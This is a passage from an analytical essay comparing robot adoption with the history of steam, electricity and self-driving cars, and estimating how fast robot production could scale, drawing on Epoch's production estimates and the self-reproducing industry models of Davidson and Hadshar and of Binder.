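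This history weakens one argument for humanoid robots, that they can take over human jobs without changes to the workplace. Like the motor that turned the old shafts, a humanoid in an unchanged factory may be easy to install but miss most of the possible gain. Amazon instead rearranged the surroundings of its Vulcan arms, which already do useful work. Still, an easy first step can be worth taking if it persuades owners to try the technology.

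### Do the waves fade?

Even if a general-purpose technology eventually speeds up growth, the speed-up may not last. The economist Robert Gordon made this case in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). He distinguishes three waves of inventions: the first based on steam and railways, the second on electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and chemicals, and the third on computers. The second wave supported about eighty years of fast American productivity growth, until the early 1970s. The third brought a revival that lasted only from 1996 to 2004.

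Part of Gordon's explanation is that some improvements can happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly become faster since. Running water saves a household from carrying buckets, but a second tap saves very little work. On this view, later inventions build on earlier ones but have less left to improve.

Crafts reproduces figures that fit the first part of the computer story. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.4% a year in 1974–90 and by 2.4% in 1996–2001. Computers and related equipment already contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in the earlier period, more than steam ever did in Britain. A technology's contribution to growth can therefore peak higher than steam's and still fade sooner.

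The contributions from different uses of a technology also decline at different times. Railways' contribution fell from 0.26 points a year to 0.07 after 1870, once Britain had built most of its network, but steamships and factory engines made up much of the loss. Crafts rejects the theory that exhausted steam technology caused a late nineteenth-century British slowdown, since steam's total contribution fell by only about 0.1 points.

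Gordon's argument is stronger as a description of the past than as a forecast. One would expect slow productivity growth at the end of an old wave of inventions, but also at the start of a new one, as in American factories before 1919. Gordon's figures can't be used to tell which is happening, but they are evidence against the idea that each industrial revolution automatically brings a faster one.

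### How many decades did it take?

The evidence partly supports the claim that early steps speed up later ones. Early inventions often made later ones possible, and the best steam engines improved about three times as fast in the seventy years after 1772 as in the sixty years before. But progress did not accelerate continuously. Patents, cheap coal and existing factories held back improvements that engineers already knew how to make or were close to making.

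Inventions took decades to have their main effect on national productivity. Crafts counts about 80 years from Watt's engine to steam's main effect in Britain, and about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to electricity's main effect in America. How strongly this suggests that later technologies take effect sooner depends on where one starts counting. Electricity's lag is almost 90 years if counted from 1831, when Michael Faraday showed how to generate a current with a moving magnet, and steam's is almost 140 if counted from Newcomen's engine.

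Robots also lack a clear starting date. A 40-year lag would have ended in 2001 if it began with Ernst's block-stacking arm in 1961, but would end in 2063 if it began with the first vision-language-action model in 2023. David warned in *Computer and Dynamo* that the comparison between computers and electricity has many limits if taken literally, and the same caution applies to robots. These lags also describe whole economies, not individual businesses. Cornish mine owners saved coal as soon as they installed a Watt engine, and a warehouse can profit from a good robot long before robots affect national statistics.

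The causes of past delays are more useful than their lengths. Steam power was delayed largely because people lacked knowledge, such as how to build safe high-pressure boilers and why high pressure saved fuel. AI that does engineering work might considerably shorten that kind of delay. Electricity was delayed largely because owners were slow to replace buildings and machines that still worked, and better AI would do much less to speed that up. Robots probably face both kinds of delay, so their abilities could improve quickly while their effect on the economy still takes decades.

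## When does early progress predict what follows?

A small start is poor evidence of whether a technology will keep growing, because those that do and those that stall can look identical at first. Steam engines and electric motors had little effect on the economy for decades and then a large one, but people mostly remember the technologies that kept growing, so these two cases are weak evidence that today's robots will do the same.

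### Three curves with one beginning

A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially. An S-curve begins in the same way, but its growth slows as it nears a ceiling. The most common version, the logistic curve, follows

growth rate = k × N × (1 − N/L)

N is the current amount, L is the ceiling and k sets the speed of the early growth. While N is much smaller than L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and has no visible effect. The invented figures below show the number of robots in use, in thousands, for an exponential and two S-curves that start with the same k.

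| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

The columns differ by at most about 3% for the first five years, but by year 15 the largest number is 34 times the smallest. Real counts are much too rough to show a 3% difference. Research firms' figures for humanoid shipments in 2025, for example, differ by more than a third. With disagreements that large, an analyst couldn't reliably tell the exponential from the lower S-curve until about year nine, when the S-curve is already a third of the way to its ceiling.

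*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why better statistics don't solve this. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate, k, but almost none about the ceiling, L. Some S-curves are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point couldn't show where the ceiling is. Early buyers also differ from later ones, so orders from performers and researchers, for example, reveal little about how many households or factories will ever want a humanoid.

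Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to set the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted turning point usually lands close to the present, which on a logistic curve puts the ceiling at about twice today's level. Analysts have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s. A paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had already been at least ten times that many cases.

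The same dispute has arisen over AI. The research organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It found that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the turning point in June 2025, eight months before publication. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fitted turning point to be that recent whether or not progress was slowing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

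Their more useful idea is that overall progress may be the product of several S-curves. One method improves quickly and levels off, another takes over, and the total looks exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. Robotics may be following a similar pattern, moving from imitation of human operators to broad training on many tasks, and then to learning from practice. If so, progress will stay smooth only if people keep inventing new methods, and the trend so far doesn't guarantee that they will.

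The sceptics' argument that all growth must end also doesn't help them much. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes, a curve can level off many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Companies had shipped roughly 40,000 humanoids by mid-2026. A ceiling of one for every ten people would be about 20,000 times higher, so knowing that it existed would be little help in predicting the next ten years.

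### The inventions that stalled

Suppose a hundred inventions start small and improve quickly, and ten of them transform the economy. A historian who studies only those ten will find that they all started small. An investor looking at a new invention needs to know what share of small, fast-improving inventions succeed. That share is 10%, and finding it requires counting the other ninety. Histories of industrial revolutions likewise include steam and electricity because they succeeded.

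Early gains in the speed of passenger aircraft did not predict later ones. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 200 miles an hour, the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600 and Concorde, which entered service in 1976, at about 1,350. Speeds had more than doubled twice in forty years. Today's airliners are about as fast as the 707, though another doubling would have brought them to about 2,700 miles an hour by the mid-1990s. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde burned at least as much fuel across the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying about four times as many passengers. Its sonic boom also kept it off many routes, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973.

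Nuclear power got much further before it stalled. World nuclear capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 1960 to about 130 gigawatts in 1980, doubling about every three years. Another twenty years at that pace would have brought it to about 17,000 gigawatts by 2000, but it reached only about 350. Capacity has grown by about a fifth since 1990. In the United States, reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s, so costs rose as utilities built more. The obstacle wasn't purely technical, since France increased the share of its electricity that came from reactors from less than a tenth in the early 1970s to about three-quarters by 1990.

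An analyst in 1970 who extrapolated from the good data available on both technologies would have been badly wrong about both. A technology can also fail without such a record of success. Brooks points out in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every company formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a proposal for trains in near-vacuum tubes, has shut down.

### What kept the others going?

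Comparing these cases suggests three conditions for early gains to lead to further gains. Using the technology has to help improve the next version. Each stage has to earn enough to fund the next, or at least attract continued funding. And the other things the technology needs, such as buildings, permits or other machines, which economists call complements, have to improve fast enough not to hold back overall progress.

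| Technology | Did use improve the next version? | Did early use pay? | Slowest complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Cornwall | Yes, once mines published engine results | Yes, in saved coal | Accurate metalworking, then strong boilers |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, first mainly for lighting | Factory buildings |
| Supersonic airliners | Hardly, with 14 aircraft and no successor | No, governments paid to develop Concorde | Permission to fly over land |
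| Nuclear power | Partly, but later American plants cost more | For some early plants | Construction, licensing and public consent |

The conditions come from these same four cases, so the table's good fit isn't a test of them. The table also shows that a slow complement can delay progress without preventing it, as old factory buildings did with the main gains from electricity. Concorde's noise, by contrast, did not diminish with time.

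The feedback condition is the hardest to check from outside. Costs usually fall as output rises, but both also change over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative output were only slightly better than forecasts based only on the date. So a robot maker whose costs fall while its sales grow hasn't shown that the sales caused the fall. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that depends on the technology. A steady percentage fall is therefore a more reasonable starting assumption than an accelerating one, although technologies with long cost records are also partly selected for having survived.

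Robots only partly meet the feedback condition. Models have learned from earlier models' work, and AI agents have improved robots' training, but only in laboratories. Nobody has yet shown that a thousand robots at customers' sites make the next model better than a hundred would.

Payment is the condition that humanoid robots meet least well. Agility, for example, still depends on investors, whereas companies such as Amazon already get useful work out of warehouse arms. Investors can provide the money in place of customers for years, as they have with self-driving cars, so this condition depends on whether they keep funding companies until the losses end.

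How much the slow complements hold a robot back depends on where it works. A warehouse owner can rearrange the shelves and fence off the robot, which costs money but takes months rather than decades. A household can do little of either. The lack of durable touch sensors also matters more in homes, where objects vary most. So if early gains start to compound, the most likely place is a warehouse or factory, and a breakthrough there might take a long time to reach homes.

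### From the desert to the city

Self-driving cars are robots whose task is navigation, and they are the nearest precedent for other robots. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. The longest distance driven in the contest had grown about 18-fold in 19 months.

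A car that could finish the race was still very far from being a safe driver. In the human benchmark in Waymo's safety data, drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. The distance between failures would have to double about 15 times to get from 132 miles to 4.8 million. That would have happened by 2011 at the pace set between the two races, or by 2020 at one doubling a year, which is still very fast. These dates mean little, because getting stuck in a desert ditch is a different kind of failure from injuring someone, but the size of the gap explains why a working prototype seemed so close to a product.

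Forecasters in the 2010s made this mistake repeatedly. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024 after spending over $10 billion.

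By 2023, self-driving cars had missed nearly every deadline set for them. Waymo's business then grew rapidly. The figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

| Date | Rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
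| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

Waymo was providing 10,000 rides a week in 2023, after nearly twenty years of work, and 25 times as many within two years. A forecast based on the slow early progress would have missed this growth. eWeek then extrapolated from the 25-fold increase and projected a million rides a week by early 2026, which was about twice the actual number. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was on track to pass a million by the end of the year, but on 2 December UA.News still put the figure at more than 500,000.

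California publishes better data than Waymo does. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. At 50% a year, rides double about every 20 months. The slowdown since April could mean that growth is following an S-curve and approaching its ceiling. It could also be temporary, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer and has since received permission to operate in many more counties. As with the table of invented numbers, only later data will show which explanation is right.

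### A safe driver with odd gaps

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. According to Waymo's data, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street, and 82% fewer with any injury. They had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark, and that difference is far too large to be luck. The data don't settle whether the cars also reduce deaths, because there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, and even an average human driver would be involved in only a few over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and Quartz notes that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped.

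On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. The company later recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Federal investigators are also looking into cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo had installed a software update meant to prevent them, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving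 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

A self-driving car can be much safer than people on average and still fail in rare situations that a learner would handle correctly. These situations are the last to appear in the data, and they can delay expansion even when the car's average safety record is excellent.

Waymo meets the payment condition only with money from investors and lenders. Its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's accounts separately. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and pays for expansion partly with $16 billion raised in February and a $5 billion loan in October. In California,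 its cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter without a passenger.

The evidence of feedback is mixed. Waymo's collisions in California, including slight contact, fell from about 10 to 6 per million miles between the second and third quarters. But its cars needed help from a remote worker 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. If that rate doesn't fall, Waymo will need more remote workers as its fleet grows, and its costs will fall more slowly than its founders and backers once hoped.

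The history of self-driving cars fits what an Econlib interview with Brooks (2018) calls Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Optimists expected the cars too soon, and sceptics wrongly took the missed dates as evidence that they would never work. But Amara's law doesn't specify how long the short run is, so we can't use it to judge whether robots today are more like self-driving cars in 2005 or in 2023.

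### How a home differs from a road

Self-driving cars had several advantages that home robots lack. A car has one job and three main controls, and it has to avoid touching things, while a home robot has to handle them all day. People also drive with the same wheel and pedals that the software controls, so an ordinary car with sensors can record both the scene and the right response. Ordinary housework doesn't produce equivalent recordings, because people only work through a robot's motors when they teleoperate it. A company can use its map of a street for thousands of passengers, but a map of a kitchen serves one household and goes out of date when they buy a new appliance.

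Income also differs, because a taxi can earn fares day and night, while a home robot that does three hours of chores a day has to earn back its price from those hours alone.

On the other hand, most household mistakes do little harm. A robot that dropped one shirt in every hundred would be excellent, even though a car that crashed on one trip in every hundred would be unusable. A home robot can also work slowly, or stop and ask for help, without blocking traffic. Home robots may therefore not need many of the 15 doublings it took to get from a desert race to a safe car. The exceptions are jobs near stoves, stairs and small children, and any heavy humanoid that could fall on someone.

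Home robots will probably need less time than self-driving cars did to get from their first reliable performance to their first customers. But going from one chore to all the chores in a house will probably take longer than it took cars to expand to new cities, because driving in a new city is much more like driving in the old one than cooking is like folding laundry.

### Brooks's four speeds

Brooks's essay, from August 2026, explains errors like these by separating four processes that people tend to confuse.

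| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to their success with images in 2012 |
| Hype | Months | "AI agents", which went from nothing in mid-2025 to adverts on San Francisco's buses |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Self-driving cars, which he first heard a talk about in 1987 |
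| Change to the whole economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Home electrification, air travel and shipping containers |

Brooks says that once a research idea works, a gold rush often follows, with an important variation appearing every six months or so. Robot AI looks like that now. People who live through a gold rush tend to expect deployment to move at the same pace, but deployment depends on factories, suppliers and customer support. Brooks says a Waymo recently dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

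The distinction is right, and it matches the evidence on electricity and on Waymo, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. Brooks chose the examples after knowing how long they took. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on American productivity, less than his minimum. Hardware can also spread quickly. More than half of American adults owned a smartphone six years after the first iPhone went on sale.

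One of Brooks's readers suggested that these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and that there was no reason to think so. But at least some evidence supports the reader. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) estimates that the internet took about 16 years to spread through a typical country, from 1% to 99% of its eventual level, compared with about 60 years for electrification and 100 for steam power. However, this measures how fast people got connected, which can happen long before businesses reorganise around the technology.

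Smartphones and the internet also had what they depended on already in place. Early internet users, for example, could often connect through their existing telephone lines. Humanoids might spread quickly for the same reason if they worked well enough in buildings as they are now, but for now Agility has to keep its working robots in enclosures.

### Could AI remove the wait?

A more radical reply to Brooks is that his time scales reflect how slowly people work, and that AI could do much of that work faster. An AI system could redesign a factory's layout in an afternoon, write the software that connects a robot to the stock system and train the robot for a new product overnight. AI could also help new companies, which have no old equipment to protect, take business from firms that hesitate. If human delays account for most of the 40 years that electricity took, the next transition could be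 much shorter.

This argument is good for planning, engineering and training, but weaker for everything else, including old buildings that still work. AI also still needs permits from regulators, and California took away Waymo's access to freeways less than a week after the first November incident. Waymo is also evidence against blaming slow adoption on a lack of machine intelligence. By its own figures, its cars already cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, yet it has only 4,488 of them in a country with nearly 300 million vehicles.

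Some evidence also takes time to collect, however capable the system that analyses it. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million working hours. Even if the robots cause no serious injuries, the test needs about three million hours. Ten robots working 20 hours a day would take 41 years, and a thousand would take five months, but the company would first need permission to let a thousand unproven robots work around people.

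## How fast could robots multiply if they helped to build robots?

People still do most of the work of building robots, so robots can multiply only as fast as people build factories and make parts. If robots did that work, more robots would build the next ones faster. This feedback loop hasn't started, so nobody has measured it. But researchers have estimated how fast ordinary production could grow, and how much faster it might grow if robots took over the work.

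### How fast is production growing now?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the output of five types of robot in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
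| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

They distrust the figure for humanoids because early doublings are easy and most humanoids so far have gone to research or marketing rather than useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security. Still, humanoid makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines, so investment could sustain the growth.

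Projections are very sensitive to the doubling time. The table starts from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and runs for six years.

| Doubling time | Doublings by 2031 | Humanoids made in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 65 million |
| 9 months | 8 | 4 million |
| 24 months | 3 | 128,000 |

The trend has slowed only slightly so far. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That would mean a doubling time of just under seven months from Epoch's starting figure, or seven to eight months from IDC's higher count for 2025.

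The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks this autumn, as Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports. At the same rate of production, the next doubling will take four weeks. Factories may also be making robots faster than customers want them. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that Chinese companies have shown they can build humanoids in large numbers, but not yet that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

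### What if everyone suddenly wanted one?

Suppose in a few years robots can do most manual work. Orders for robots would then far exceed what factories could make. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases where demand for a complicated product jumped, and compared annual output growth before and after the jump. A growth factor of 2 means output doubled in a year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | After ÷ before |
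|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

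From these they take 1.4 to 2.2 times as the typical speed-up, leaving out the highest and lowest cases. Quadruped output, for example, now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The speed-up would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double about every five to seven months.

The wartime cases may be too optimistic, because governments could order car factories to make tanks. They may also be too pessimistic, because a robot that could replace a large share of manual labour would have a far bigger market than any fighter plane. Even with heavy government spending and the urgency of war, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

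Denain and Rivière assume that factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. If the jump in demand came then, production would rise to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030 at the historical speed-up. They also checked whether companies could get the necessary factories and parts.

### Factories and gears

A new factory in China takes six to nine months to build with an unlimited budget, but more often takes ten to twelve. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building capacity.

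Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That estimate assumes that Agility's factory in Oregon reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes at most 500. But the assumed output per square foot is plausible, because it is close to what car factories already achieve.

Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the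 thighs. At six per robot, that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other uses.

Reducer production is easier to scale up than chip production, because reducers don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres, not nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, so the robots that would be most useful in a home may also be the slowest to multiply. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

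Their range for the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand, is:

- **Clearly achievable:** 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year
- **Plausible:** 5 to 10 million a year, if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule
- **Only if things go unusually well:** more than 15 million a year, probably with simple hands

The whole range depends on a jump in demand that may not come. Even 10 million robots a year is small next to the billions of people who do physical work. At that rate, building one billion robots would take a century.

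### When would robots speed up their own production?

Denain and Rivière mostly left out robots that build robots, reasoning that this would matter only once many capable robots were already at work. Robotic arms already weld and assemble parts of other robots, but people design, supply and repair the production lines.

For a loop to sustain itself, robots have to build new robots faster than old ones wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a ratio:

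robots built per robot per year ÷ share of robots retired per year

The loop sustains its own growth only if the ratio is above 1. If robots last five years, each robot has to account for more than one new robot in that time. The ratio could rise if having more robots made each of them more productive. Zaccone and colleagues couldn't estimate the ratio because no production data exist yet.

Putting robots on the assembly line would hardly speed up robot production, because the shortage is of gears and buildings rather than assembly workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. If one robot could replace one worker, those factories could replace all their staff with less than five days' output. A film of humanoids assembling humanoids would therefore be weak evidence that a loop had begun. To remove the shortage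 of gears and buildings, robots would also have to cut the gears, smelt the metal, and build the power stations and the next factory.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar call the full loop an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

People still do the physical work in the first stage, but AI directs them. Workers might wear phones or other sensors, so that an AI system could see what they were doing and advise them from moment to moment. AI would also plan the work of whole factories. None of this needs better robots, so it could come early. Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold:

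| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |

The factors multiply to 12, rounded to 10. This looks high. Twice as many workers won't make twice as many goods unless they also have more machines. The factor of 3 depends on good management closing nearly the whole gap between average and top firms. The researcher Damon Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between factories to things AI could fix, such as management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, he also puts a factory at the 90th percentile only about 50% above the average.

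Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. A network of mines, factories and machines would make all of its own parts, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the machines wouldn't look like people. In the third stage, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be faster because small things, such as bacteria, reproduce faster than large ones, such as animals. Nobody has built such machines, and this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

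### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of self-reproducing robots in two ways, both assuming today's hardware and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One way to estimate this is to ask how long factories would take to produce their own value in new factories. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If everything they added had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Construction time and labour costs would lengthen this, but robots could shorten it by working through the night. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, giving an estimate of a year or less.

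The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot built in an existing factory. Rapid growth would require new factories, which would have to earn back their cost within one doubling instead of over ten years or so. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineering might lower it to about one.

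Another weakness of the payback method is that it uses today's wages. If robots became plentiful, the price of manual work would fall and each robot would earn less, although robots would also become cheaper to make. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such high returns would attract heavy outside investment, so robots could multiply faster than their own earnings would allow, up to the rate at which factories could build them.

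Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take around a year, but they end their appendix with "a few years", so the estimate is rough. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Why they expect it to get faster

If robots stayed equally hard to make, their doubling time would stay the same. But if experience halved the work needed to build a robot, the same number of robots could build twice as many in the same time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If each doubling cut the work by 20%, it would take about three doublings.

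Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Robots, compared with the start | Years needed, no learning | Years needed, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3 | 3 |
| 64 times | 6 | 4.5 |
| 512 times | 9 | 5.3 |
| 4,096 times | 12 | 5.6 |

If this pattern continued, there would be an infinite number of robots by year six, so something has to break it. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. But this shows only that some complex things can reproduce that quickly. Building robots also requires making materials such as steel, which animals don't need to reproduce.

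The acceleration depends on whether robots get cheaper because more are made. In the cost records of other technologies, time predicted falling costs almost as well as the number of units produced. If time is the main cause, building robots more quickly wouldn't bring the savings forward by much, and the right-hand column would look more like the middle one. AI that did years of engineering in weeks could change this, but then the acceleration would come more from AI research than from the number of robots.

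### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces these rough ratios with data on the whole supply chain. Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work with today's production methods. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other.

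An invented example shows the method. An industrial park makes all its own buildings and machines, including its robots, and these are worth $100 million in total. Each year it makes $150 million worth of goods. It uses up $75 million of these as materials, parts and power, and another $10 million to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $65 million can go into expanding the park.

growth rate = (output − materials − replacements) / equipment = (150 − 75 − 10) / 100 = 0.65 a year

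If the park reinvests this surplus continuously, it doubles in 0.69 / 0.65 years, or about 13 months (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If the owners take half the surplus, the park doubles in about 26 months.

An ordinary industrial park with the same surplus couldn't grow like this, because its new machines would stand idle without new workers. Binder thinks this is the main reason economies grow so slowly today. They consume about four-fifths of what they make, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

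The real calculation has to cover hundreds of industries that depend on each other, since a steel mill needs electricity and a power station needs steel. It finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* gives the details and adds the complications one at a time. The figures are doubling times in years.

| Assumptions, added one after another | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
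|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Industries pay for robots ($30,000 each) and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the figures in the second row would rise to 2.1 and 1.5 years. Data from other rich countries give results similar to America's. "About a year" is therefore a fair summary for an economy that runs its factories day and night and reinvests nearly everything. With ordinary consumption, two to three years is a better estimate.

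Today's economy also makes the wrong mix of goods for such growth. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% of the mix that grows fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the shift from today's mix to that one and finds that the first doubling of energy output would take about four years and the second about two. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories ran day and night. The early robot numbers are roughly in line with Epoch's estimates of what gear makers could supply.

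Humanoid production is already doubling faster than Binder's automated economy would. A tiny industry can grow quickly for a while because it can buy steel and motors and hire workers from the vast economy around it. A self-reproducing economy has to expand its own supply of all of these together, so rapid growth in humanoid shipments isn't a sign that robots have begun to multiply by themselves.

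Binder thinks that different production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of those methods are old. An American steel mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern mill but less machinery per ton of steel, which would make sense again if robots made labour cheap. The four-to-eight-month estimate relies on more guesses than the yearly one. Delays also matter more at that speed, because an economy that doubles every six months would double twice in the time it takes to build a factory, if construction takes a year.

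### The condition behind all of this

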